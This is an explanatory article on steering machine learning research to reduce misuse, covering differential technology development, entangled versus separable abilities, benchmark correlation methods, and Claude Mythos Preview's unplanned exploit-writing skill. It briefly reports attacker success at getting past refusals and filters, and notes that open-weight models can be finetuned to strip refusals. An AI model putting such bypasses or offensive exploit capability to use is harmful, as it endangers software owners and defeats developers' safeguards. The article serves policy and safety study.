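# Steering Machine Learning Research Toward Beneficial Capabilities to Reduce Misuse

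## What it means to steer research toward beneficial capabilities

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its products help doctors read medical images and help fraudsters write convincing messages, and the same product often has both helpful and harmful uses. Steering research toward beneficial capabilities means trying to shift that balance early, by having researchers, companies and funders consider who could do damage with the results when they choose what to study, what to train and whom to serve. The worry behind it goes back at least to 2018, when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues) asked engineers to let the possibility of misuse influence their priorities.

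### The basic terms

A *model* is the program that training produces, and a *capability* is anything someone can get a model to do, whether or not it normally would. If a chatbot declines to write a virus that wipes hard drives, then writes one for a user who claims to be teaching a class on the subject, it already had the capability when it declined.

*Misuse* is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as a blackmailer using an image generator to fake intimate pictures of a victim. The term does not cover accidents or systems that go wrong without anyone intending it.

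*Dual-use* means usable for both beneficial and harmful ends. In defence policy, the word often has a narrower sense, technology with both civilian and military uses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that finds software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that can let an intruder into a computer. A company that wants to repair a flaw and a thief who wants to break in through it both have to find it first, and the work of finding it is the same.

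A *general-purpose model* learns from broad data, and people use it for many tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, handles text, images and audio, and can summarise a contract or write computer code. A *narrow model* does well in only one domain, such as chess. The border between them is blurry, because a model that learned from narrow data can still have fairly broad uses. AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts the structures of biological molecules. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count it as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to related tasks, like predicting where a small molecule will bind to a protein.

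Developers build a general-purpose model in stages. The first and largest is *pretraining*, in which the model learns from a very large body of data, such as text from across the internet for a language model. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine what the model outputs. *Finetuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a developer training a general-purpose model further on radiological images. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while finetuning can be cheap enough for a small group that could not afford pretraining.

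That matters most for an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one.

### Steering and refusal

The familiar protection against misuse works on a finished model. The developer trains it to refuse certain requests, and may put a filter around it that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Neither step removes the capability, so everything depends on the refusal and the filter holding. Often they don't. In November 2025 an interim update, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. This was after a year in which developers had made real progress against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. (The figure describes skilled people in tests. It does not mean that half of all would-be criminals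 get what they want.)

Open weights make the problem harder. The filter is part of the service around the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it and try to finetune away the refusals. The same update put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a safeguard on a closed model may help for only months before a comparable model is available without it.

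The question is whether choices about what to research and what to train can reduce misuse below the level that refusals and filters leave. The fair comparison is with a field that follows commercial demand and scientific curiosity and adds safeguards at the end. Steering can't be expected to eliminate misuse. The same choices can also hold back useful work, and a policy that prevented a handful of crimes but gave up a large number of medicines would fail by its own standard.

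### Three points at which one can steer

The earliest point at which research can be steered is the choice of problems the field works on. A group that knows how to make models find software flaws could spend the next two years making them write reliable repairs. If it succeeds and publishes, every laboratory can use the method, including those that never thought about misuse. This wide reach makes working at this level attractive but also dangerous, because a published method spreads just as easily to people who find a harmful use that its inventors missed. How to get researchers to choose different problems, including through funding and career incentives, is a large subject of its own.

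Developers can also steer what a particular model learns. They already clean and filter data before pretraining, and Bengio and colleagues mention that this stage can include removing examples that contain dangerous knowledge. A developer might leave out papers on making viruses more transmissible. One company can do this without anyone else's agreement, but it changes only one model, and a competitor can still train a model on those papers.

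Finally, a developer can leave a capability intact and restrict who may use it. For AI abilities relevant to hacking, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) sorts the options into promoting access, managing it, and denying it by default. Access can also be partial, because a model is only one piece of what a customer receives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the language model, which generates outputs, from an agent, which adds the means to choose and carry out actions, and from the deployed service, which includes permissions and infrastructure. A company could let the public ask questions about a piece of code but give only vetted security teams the agent that attacks a running network. The developer can no longer restrict access once the model's weights are public.

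The three can partly substitute for one another. If nobody can find a way to train the useful part of an ability without the harmful part, developers have to rely more on restricting access. A developer who intends to publish the weights can't rely on that, and has to limit what the model learns instead.

### Differential technology development

The best-known theory of steering, *differential technology development*, comes from outside machine learning. It means speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. Nielsen (2024) reprints Bostrom's passage on the idea in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* and argues with it almost paragraph by paragraph.

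Bostrom was pessimistic about bans. He argued that if a technology is feasible and lucrative, somebody in a world of many independent powers will probably build it. A leaky ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, where a little cheating does a little damage, but not for a destructive machine that copies itself, where a single breach could end humanity. People can still affect how fast technologies develop, and potentially in what order, so he thought they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology, that meant developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics as early as possible, and biological weapons as late as possible. He regarded advances that help attack and defence equally as roughly neutral for security, though they might be well worth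 having for other reasons.

Nielsen thinks this gives up on bans too quickly. A door lock won't stop a determined burglar, but people are still better off with one. Nielsen also suspects that public opposition to nuclear power delayed or stopped some commercially promising designs by making them expensive to pursue, without any law against them.

In *Differential technology development*, published twenty years after Bostrom's paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett, Dafoe and Sandberg (2022) turned the idea into a proposal for research policy. Earlier efforts at responsible innovation had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time. Sandbrink and colleagues instead study how the technologies in a whole portfolio affect each other's risks.

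Their central distinction is between a technology that reduces the risk of another and a low-risk substitute for it. For example, carbon capture keeps part of a coal power station's emissions out of the air while the station keeps running, whereas solar panels can make the station unnecessary by supplying the electricity instead. A substitute lowers risk only if people actually switch to it, so adding solar panels doesn't reduce emissions if coal plants burn as much as before.

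The online summary *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept* further divides risk-reducing technologies. A *safety technology* modifies the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does. A *defensive technology* lowers the danger without changing the risky technology. Vaccines are an example, since they make the target harder to hurt but do nothing to the weapon. In machine learning, a model that finds software flaws would be defensive in the hands of the people who maintain the software. A narrow model would be a substitute if it did a job that people would otherwise need a general model to do.

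Sandbrink and colleagues call the approach one lens for generating options, which then need wider scrutiny. They say it requires that someone can anticipate what a technology will do and that someone can change when it arrives. They judge both conditions "sometimes viable". The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the approach but keeps that judgment, along with AI and synthetic biology as the emerging technologies to which the approach might apply.

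### Too general to select, or open to influence?

People disagree about whether steering can work for AI even before they consider experiments. One view is that AI abilities are too general to select by purpose. Broad pretraining produces one model that supports many applications, and the developer cannot choose which. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) calls AI the quintessential dual-use technology because it applies nearly everywhere. In a later book chapter, *Differential Technology Development*, even Sandberg, an advocate of the approach, lists general-purpose technologies among the cases where it is less likely to succeed, because their effects are hard to predict and usually mixed.

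It is hard to predict whether even simpler technologies will reduce risk. Nielsen gives the example of a seemingly defensive shield against nuclear missiles, which would let a country strike first with less fear of retaliation. Nielsen also cites Bostrom's 2002 paper, which recommended reaching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) early because it would help against the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would say that work on superintelligence reduces risk.

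Steering research also depends on what other groups do. Sandberg discusses Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that if research continues at all, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. A related argument, the *unilateralist's curse*, is that restraint is fragile because a single group can undo it. Suppose that N well-meaning groups could each release something harmful, and that each has an independent probability p of wrongly judging the release to be a good idea. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 5%, the chance is 64% with twenty groups and more than 99% with a hundred. Real laboratories read each other's papers and talk, so their mistakes are not independent and the actual figures will differ, but the chance of a release still rises with the number of groups.

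The opposing view is that people can influence the order and direction of progress enough to matter. Its defenders can accept the completion conjecture because it concerns which technologies eventually exist, not the order in which they arrive. Defences that arrive a few years before the attack may prevent most of the harm. Sandberg's current example is quantum-resistant encryption, which engineers are putting in place before anyone has a quantum computer that can break existing encryption.

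Solar power is the best evidence that deliberate effort can change a technology's timing. Governments and researchers pushed it as a substitute for fossil fuels while it was still uncompetitive, and the price of a module fell by about 20% with every doubling of the total volume shipped. At that rate, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold growth in volume, cut the price to about 11% of its starting level. Sandberg sets aside the Manhattan and Apollo projects as models because each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. The reasoning behind the unilateralist's curse also favors good projects, since a protective technology needs only one funder who sees its value, even if many others pass it over.

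Sandberg's survey of past bans also gives this side some support. No ban was completely effective, but restrictions worked better where the infrastructure was large, expensive and visible. They also affected research more than technologies already in circulation, since researchers mostly work in the open and need funding. Restrictions would probably work better on pretraining a leading model than on finetuning an open-weight model on rented chips, which seems similar to the encryption software that the US government tried and failed to contain in the 1990s.

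The solar example has a limit that underlies much of the disagreement about AI. Coal and solar are separate industries, so a government can subsidise one without helping the other. But a single training run may produce the ability to exploit software flaws and the ability to defend against them at the same time, in which case developers can't deliver the defensive ability first. Steering therefore depends heavily on whether a harmful ability is *separable*, meaning that developers can raise or lower it without changing the others much, or *entangled* with the abilities that people want.

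## Why machine learning research yields abilities that serve many ends

Entangled abilities are common in machine learning, for reasons that have little to do with misuse. Researchers use methods that work on almost any subject. Models trained on broad data learn skills that many tasks share, and some hard skills seem to depend on easier ones. Developers also have a financial incentive to build general models, since after paying for one they can sell it for thousands of purposes. Developers have much more choice about some of these causes than others.

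### Methods that work on any subject

Training a model is mostly arithmetic on its weights. The model produces an output, a formula scores it, and a program called an *optimiser* nudges each weight in the direction that would have improved the score. The optimiser receives only numbers, and the procedure is the same whether the output was a diagnosis or a piece of malware.

The popular optimiser Adam works at very different scales. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, used it to train tiny networks to solve puzzles about strings of zeros and ones. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used a variant of it to improve Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight programming model with a trillion weights.

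*Reinforcement learning* is just as portable. In this training, a model attempts a task, a check scores the attempt, and the optimiser makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Mehta and colleagues recount that researchers established training with automatic checks on mathematics and instruction-following, then extended it to short programs and later to long software projects. Their scoring rule is R = G × F, where F is the fraction of the requested checks that an attempt passes, and G is 1 if everything that worked before still works and 0 if anything broke. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 checks and breaks nothing scores 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks an existing feature scores 0. Nothing in the rule is specific to software, so anyone who can write automatic checks for another kind of work can reuse it.

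The tasks, the data and the checks depend on the application. Mehta and colleagues needed 1,700 expert-written tasks. A research group that wants to favour defenders can therefore probably do more by building tasks than by building a better optimiser, which would help everyone equally.

### Skills that many tasks share

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text on many subjects, from court rulings to recipes. Some of what it learns is useful for only one subject, but the ability to follow an argument through several steps helps with nearly all of them. Because pretraining mixes the subjects together, it is hard to observe whether an ability learned from one subject helps with another. Training an existing model further on one subject and then testing it on others provides clearer evidence.

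In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight model, Qwen3-14B-Base, using only mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13.0% to 55.7%. Its score on a programming test also rose, from 29.7% to 40.6%, although the training included no programming. Another copy of the model learned by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions. It scored almost as well in the competition, at 52.0%, but its programming score fell to 21.9%. Training in one subject can therefore improve or weaken another ability, depending on the training method.

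Training a model on one kind of work can also improve its performance on work that looks quite different. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a model on 363 office tasks involving things like spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None involved software engineering, yet the model's success rate at fixing problems in real software rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The share of attempts in which it ran a formal test of its work nearly doubled. Ritchie and colleagues think the model got better at staying on track, which includes remembering the original requirements and checking the result, though they call the causal link a hypothesis.

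Mehta and colleagues reached a similar view from coding tasks. Before training, most of their model's failures on one test were near-misses, with the median failed attempt passing 86% of the target checks. They concluded that the model mainly carried over "a way of finishing work" to new tests. Both studies come from Surge AI, which sells training tasks and has a stake in showing that a small set of them helps broadly. If the conclusion is right, it makes steering harder, because checking that a job is finished helps both a bookkeeper and an extortionist, and a developer can't leave that habit out of a model without making the model worse for both.

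In mathematics, at least, models seem to improve more on a problem after training on others that share its method of reasoning than on others that share its topic. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) compares models finetuned on worked solutions of each kind. For a geometry problem that calls for the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two), the training solutions might come from other geometry or from number theory solved with the same principle. Solutions that shared the method helped more in all 40 comparisons, across five base models. If this holds outside mathematics, a developer who removes a dangerous topic from the training data may find that the model has learned the relevant reasoning from harmless topics.

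Some subjects have less reasoning in common than others. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compares the mix of reasoning steps that models use in different subjects, on a scale where zero means the mix is identical. Mathematics and code differ by 0.18, about as much as datasets within a single subject do. Code and knowledge-heavy tasks differ by 0.69. An ability that depends on specialist facts may therefore be easier to separate from other abilities than one that depends on general problem-solving.

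Two abilities can compete when the amount of training is fixed. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared models pretrained on ten trillion tokens with and without standalone programs, using other material in place of the programs to keep the total the same. The models trained with the programs were better at programming but scored 14.38% lower on mathematics tests. Text that mixes code or mathematics with explanation better accounted for the gains in general reasoning that are commonly credited to code.

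Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, offer an explanation of why training a model on mathematics can either improve or worsen its performance on other tasks. They trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. In their theory, reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model picks each of the strategies it already has. Suppose that on a new task a model picks strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that mathematics training favours A and B. In the theory's limiting case, the model drops C and keeps the ratio between the other two, so A rises to 62.5% and B to 37.5%. The model then does better on the new task if only A works, but fails completely if only C works.

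Their measurements partly fit this. After training, one of the models used an average of 2.66 distinct approaches per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used an approach that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of those approaches may be new, and others may have been too rare to appear in 16 attempts.

### Hard skills that depend on easier ones

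Michaud and colleagues tested whether a network can fail at a hard task simply because it was not trained on the easy parts. Their task uses *parity*, which is whether a string of bits (zeros and ones) contains an odd number of ones. The string 1011 has three ones, so its parity is 1, and 1001 has two, so its parity is 0. Parity is hard to learn gradually because changing any single bit flips the answer, so someone who knows three bits out of four can still only guess.

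Each example in the experiment has 64 such bits plus four switches. Each switch has its own group of four positions among the 64. When one switch is on, the right answer is the parity of the four bits in its group. When all four are on, the right answer is the parity of all 16 bits. The network has to learn which positions belong to which switch from examples and their answers alone.

A network can compute the parity of 16 bits from the parities of four 4-bit groups. For example, if the groups are 1011, 1001, 0111 and 1000, their parities are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The parity of those four results is 1, which is also the parity of all 16 bits. A network that can already compute the parity of each group therefore has only one more 4-bit parity to learn.

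Without them, the network has to find all 16 positions together. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network doesn't try the combinations one by one, but it has almost nothing to guide it, since even 15 of the right 16 positions predict the answer no better than a coin toss.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, each from a different random start, on an equal mixture of the four small tasks and the combined one. Of these, 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples, typically needing fewer than 200 million. None of 40 networks trained on the combined task alone learned it within two billion examples. The combined task made up only a fifth of the mixture, so the successful networks did not learn it by seeing more examples of it.

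Those networks had two hidden layers, the layers of units between input and output. With a single hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the combined task, and those 19 took much longer. This fits the idea that the first layer computes the small parities and the second combines them. But that can't be the whole explanation, because even the networks with one hidden layer learned faster from the mixture than networks did from the combined task alone.

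Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects as strong. Parity is an extreme case, since partial understanding is useful on most real problems. The experiment's "broad" training also included only the hard task and its four components, so the result is a good argument for teaching a model the prerequisites of a skill but only weakly supports teaching it everything on the internet.

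Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for a similar order in real language models. They followed 91 small tasks through the pretraining of models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. Some tasks were chains of simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into "RUNNING". Skills appeared in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was 0.87 between two models from the same project, although one was trained mostly on ordinary text and the other on a mixture heavy in code.

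In 54 of 76 cases a combined task appeared no earlier than its parts, and in the other 22 it appeared before at least one of them. Liu and colleagues did not remove the simple tasks, so they did not test whether the models needed those tasks to learn the combined ones. The same order could arise just because easier tasks take less time to learn.

### One training bill, many uses

Michaud and colleagues observe that developers who want a model for one field usually finetune a general one instead of starting from scratch. Cost explains much of this. If training a general model costs F, adapting it to each use costs a, and training an equally good narrow model costs c, then N uses cost F + Na with the general model and Nc with separate models. The general model is cheaper once N is greater than F/(c − a). With invented figures of $300 million for F, $1 million for a and $10 million for c, it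 is cheaper from the 34th use onward, and a popular general model has far more uses than that.

Adapting a model can take little compute. Mehta and colleagues trained a small add-on to their trillion-weight model using 64 chips, a tiny fraction of what pretraining a leading model takes. On a test of difficult command-line work, the adapted model scored 82.0%, compared with a published 67.4% for the original. OpenAI similarly built GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for authorised security work, on top of its general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol.

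The incentive to build general models would exist even if developers could separate every harmful ability from every useful one. It is easier to change than the way networks learn, because it depends on prices. A government could subsidise narrow models, or make developers pay for more of the harm that general models cause. Neither policy would help where narrow training doesn't work, however much developers spend on it.

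### Where Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

The clearest recent example of an unplanned dual-use ability is in Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model developed by Anthropic. In April 2026, the company's researchers reported that the new model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write working *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to make software do something its owner doesn't want.

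Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for its cybersecurity skills, which they describe as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Anthropic first offered the model only to selected partners, through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing.

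An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. These figures count successful attempts, and more than one can rely on the same flaw. When Anthropic ran a formal version of the test, which left out some of the browser's usual protections, almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview still beat the older models after the testers removed those two.

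Outside evaluators agree that the skill was real. Britain's AI Security Institute found a step up over earlier models, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend, mostly on tests of exploiting flaws. Neither evaluation can establish where the skill came from, so the explanation of its origin depends on Anthropic's account. Even if the model wasn't "explicitly" trained for hacking, it may have learned some of the skill indirectly, because text from the internet includes plenty of writing about security and debugging is similar to finding flaws. The case is good evidence that a developer can produce a strong hacking ability without aiming for one, but it doesn't show that general reasoning alone was enough.

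Fixing a software flaw takes many of the same skills as exploiting it. Suppose a program sets aside space for a name of 100 characters and never checks the length. A longer name spills into memory that the program uses for something else. To fix this, a programmer has to notice the missing check, work out which inputs cause trouble and understand what happens when they arrive, all of which an attacker needs to know too. A careful programmer will also write an input that triggers the fault, to confirm that the repair works, and an attack can start from that input. Epoch AI thinks that Mythos Preview raises few false alarms about flaws partly because it is so good at writing exploits, which prove that a suspected flaw is real.

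The two jobs differ in their later steps. The programmer has to fix the flaw without breaking anything else, while the attacker has to use it to take control of the system and get past other protections. A model can be much better at one job than the other. Carlini and colleagues recall that only a month earlier Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, a gap that had mostly disappeared in the next model.

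In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also reports significant advances in both coding and security skills for a forthcoming model, Astra. In the experiments of *Feyospace-v1* (2026), however, extra training on coding sometimes improved models at hacking contests and sometimes made them substantially worse. Anthropic evidently thought security skills could be partly separated from coding, since ITPro reports that it tried to "differentially reduce" such abilities while training a later model, Claude Opus 4.7.

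### When generality is a choice

Some very capable systems are narrow. AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. DeepMind used the same learning method for each game but trained a separate network, and the chess network could only play chess. General methods can therefore produce narrow models. Michaud and colleagues give another example, self-driving cars, which do not need to learn from a huge collection of text. AlphaFold 2, also from DeepMind, learned to predict the shapes of proteins mainly from known structures and sequences, without training on unrelated subjects.

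These tasks all take a limited kind of input, so the system never has to interpret an arbitrary request. They also have plenty of relevant data, or in AlphaZero's case a way to generate it, and a clear measure of success, such as a won game or a match with a measured protein structure. For such tasks, building a general model is largely a choice about cost and convenience.

A narrow model can still be dual-use, because limiting how many tasks a model can do doesn't limit the purposes each task can serve. Knowing a protein's shape, for example, can help someone design a drug or a toxin.

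Repairing software is a harder case than chess. A model has to read unfamiliar code, as well as manuals and user complaints in ordinary language, so it probably needs fairly broad training. It is much less clear that the model needs the Roman history and home cooking that Michaud and colleagues mention among the subjects today's best coding models cover. Nobody has a reliable list of the prerequisites, so a developer would have to find them by leaving one subject at a time out of the training data and checking whether the repairs got worse.

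## Testing whether a harmful ability can be separated from useful ones

Testing whether a harmful ability is separable requires measuring both that ability and useful ones, because a model that has become worse at hacking may have become worse at everything. Most published evidence comes from comparing finished models that differ in size, data and much else, so it can show that two abilities usually rise together but not that they have to. Deliberately changing the training gives stronger evidence. Anthropic has tried this with several models since April 2026, with mixed results.

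### The procedure

The tester first defines the harmful ability narrowly. "Hacking" is too broad because it includes much of defenders' routine work. "Turning a known browser flaw into a working exploit within two hours, without human help" is better because a computer can score it and many attackers can't do it themselves. But a definition can also be too narrow. If a model fails the browser test but can still break into a company's network another way, the tester has learned little about the harm.

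The tester then picks useful abilities to measure alongside the harmful one. If the harmful ability is writing exploits, the most closely related useful abilities are finding and repairing flaws, and ordinary programming is slightly less related. Including an unrelated ability, such as mathematics, also helps the tester check whether the whole model has become weaker.

All of these tests should run with the same tools and time limits, and with refusals and filters off, because these safeguards can hide an ability the model still has. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports results from CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known flaws in real software from a description. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 78.8% of tasks without safeguards and 1.0% with them.

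The third step is to compare the model's score on the harmful task with the score its general ability predicts. The tester plots earlier models' scores on the task against an overall measure of ability, fits a line, and checks whether the new model lies above or below it. A model far below the line is weaker at the harmful task than its general ability would suggest.

The earlier results don't explain the cause, so the last step is to train two copies of a model from the same starting point, with one difference in their training, such as a set of documents or practice tasks. Both the harmful ability and related abilities are then measured in each copy.

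### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a laboratory's past models scored between 100 and 140 on a general index. Their exploit scores, in percent, were roughly the index score minus 90, with a typical error of 4 percentage points. A new model, trained without any exploit-writing tasks, scores 150 on the index. The formula predicts an exploit score of 60%, but the model scores 45%. It scores 69% on repairing flaws, about what the laboratory expected.

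The laboratory now trains a second copy that differs only in having practised writing exploits. All the numbers in this table are invented too.

| Test | With exploit practice | Without it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits | 60% | 45% | −15 |
| Finding flaws | 72% | 70% | −2 |
| Repairing flaws | 70% | 69% | −1 |
| Ordinary programming | 80% | 80% | 0 |

Whether we can call the ability separable depends on how many tasks each test contains. If a model succeeds on a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 200 tasks per test, this is about 3.5 points for each exploit score and about 5 points for the difference between them. The 15-point drop is therefore three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

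The 2-point drop in finding flaws is much less certain. Its 95% range runs from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 7, so the laboratory has shown that the harmful ability fell but not that the useful one survived. A claim of separability needs good evidence that the useful ability did not change, which takes more testing than showing that the harmful one fell. Using 2,000 tasks would shrink the margin from about 9 points to about 3. Comparing the two copies task by task also helps, because some tasks are hard for both.

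If the repair score had also fallen by 14 points, the abilities would look entangled, at least under that change. If the exploit score had stayed at 60%, the model would have learned that skill from the rest of its training.

### How closely test scores move together

Outsiders can't train a second copy of a leading model, so they mostly look at correlations between public test scores. Epoch AI took 17 tests and measured how similarly each pair ranks the models that have taken both. The median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. (Epoch's notes on method count 15 tests and in one place swap the last two figures.)

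A model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in programming almost as well as a second programming test would (0.68 versus 0.79), which is discouraging for efforts to separate abilities.

But some of these correlations depend on very few models, because Epoch required only five in common for each pair of tests. The correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. If five models finish in the same order on both tests, the correlation is 1. If the top model on one test comes last on the other and the rest keep their order, Σd² is 20 and the correlation drops to 0. One unusual model can therefore greatly change the correlation for a single pair, though it has less effect on the median of many pairs.

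*Principal component analysis* summarises many scores at once. If models are plotted by their mathematics and programming scores, the points form a long, thin cloud, since good models tend to do well on both. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is its overall score. The second component, at right angles to the first, captures the remaining variation, such as whether a model is better at programming than expected from its overall score. With thirty tests the cloud has thirty dimensions, but the method is the same.

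In the analysis behind Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained about half the variance in the scores. If thirty tests had nothing in common, each component would explain only about a thirtieth on average. All the tests counted positively towards the first component, and the twelve most important had fairly similar weights. This component is the *general capability factor*, the single dimension that explains much of the variation between models across many tests.

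The factor leaves half the variance unexplained. Much of that is probably noise, but some could come from a dangerous skill that varies quite independently of the others. None of the twelve most heavily weighted tests measures hacking or biology laboratory work, so the factor alone is weak evidence about whether those abilities vary with it.

*Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to safety tests. It gave each model a general capability score based on the first principal component, then checked how closely results on various safety tests followed that score. Many followed it closely, which lets a developer present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. If smarter models nearly always do better on a test of truthfulness, for example, a higher score may just mean that the new model is smarter. They proposed that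 safety research should aim at goals that can be empirically separated from general capability. The same check can be applied to misuse, where the worry is a harmful ability that rises whenever general capability does.

Both kinds of analysis can make abilities look more entangled than they are. Epoch warns that models from very different years will rank similarly on almost any test. One set of scores in its data covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Suppose there are three models from 2023 and three from 2025, and every newer model beats every older one on two tests. Within each year, the order on one test is the reverse of the order on the other. The rank correlation is then −1 within each year but 0.54 across all six models. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other would avoid this, but it would make the samples even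 smaller.

The choice of tests also matters. Researchers mostly write tests for abilities that someone wants, and developers then work on those abilities. Epoch also suspects that tests get more attention when leading models do badly on them. It suggests checking whether an unusual ability that developers haven't trained for also follows the general factor. But outsiders can't easily tell which abilities are unusual, because they don't know what is in the training data.

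### One ability, or many that developers pay for

Epoch offers a "deep" and a "contingent" explanation for the general factor. In the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the contingent explanation, models have many unrelated abilities that each need separate work, and developers improve them all because customers want them all.

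A table of test scores would look almost the same whether abilities improve one another or developers improve each one separately. Suppose there are ten unrelated abilities, and each improves only with its own training data. A company with a billion dollars buys twice as much data for each ability as a company with half a billion, so its model scores higher on all ten tests. A statistician would find a strong general factor in the scores, even though no ability helped any other. More scores of this kind won't settle the question, because the correlation reflects what developers chose to do, not what would happen if they chose differently.

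If the deep explanation were entirely right, a developer could reduce a model's skill with exploits only by making the whole model worse, whereas if the contingent explanation were right, the developer could stop funding work on that skill.

Epoch sees a little evidence for the contingent explanation in its second principal component. Models that score high on it are relatively good at computer tasks and relatively poor at interpreting video and at very hard mathematics. Epoch calls the component "Claudiness" because the top five models are all Claude models, while the bottom five are all from OpenAI. The pattern fits Anthropic's emphasis on programming and computer work, and suggests that such effort doesn't automatically make a model exceptional at mathematics. But the component was only borderline distinguishable from what random data would produce. Epoch thinks the money developers spend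 on specialised training data might be better evidence, though it admits that such training could still generalise well.

A model's abilities are probably partly separable, and the degree may differ from one pair of abilities to the next, so it makes sense to look at a specific pair. Huan and colleagues raised a model's programming score by training it only on mathematics, which shouldn't happen if every ability has to be trained separately. The programming score fell when they used a different method to train on mathematics, so the two don't always improve together, as they should if there were only one ability.

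### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Finding a software flaw and writing an exploit for it are closely related abilities, but the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview suggests that they can improve at very different rates. On CyberGym, which is closer to a test of finding flaws, Opus 4.6 scored 73.8% and Mythos Preview 83.1%. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report a far larger gap on ExploitGym, which gives a model two hours to write a working exploit for a flaw that developers have already patched. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 of 898 tasks and Mythos Preview on 157.

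Different starting scores don't fully explain the difference in improvement, although a model that starts at 74% has less room to improve than one that starts at 2%. Comparing the odds of success (successes divided by failures) partly accounts for this. Between the two models, the odds rose by a factor of about 1.7 on CyberGym and about 12 on ExploitGym. Both tests also contain tasks that probably no model can solve. If at most 95% of CyberGym and about 65% of ExploitGym are solvable, as Epoch AI estimates, the factors become about 2 and 14.

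A second test, ExploitBench, divides the work into stages. Cheng and colleagues found that all the models could trigger the given flaws in a piece of browser software, but in the standard set-up only Mythos Preview reached the final stage, which it did for 21 of the 41 flaws.

Epoch's June 2026 review reaches a similar view from broader evidence. It estimates that Mythos Preview has a seven-month lead, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months, based on about fifteen tests, mostly of exploits. Epoch could not make the same estimate for finding flaws because it knew of no suitable public test on which leading models still had much room to improve.

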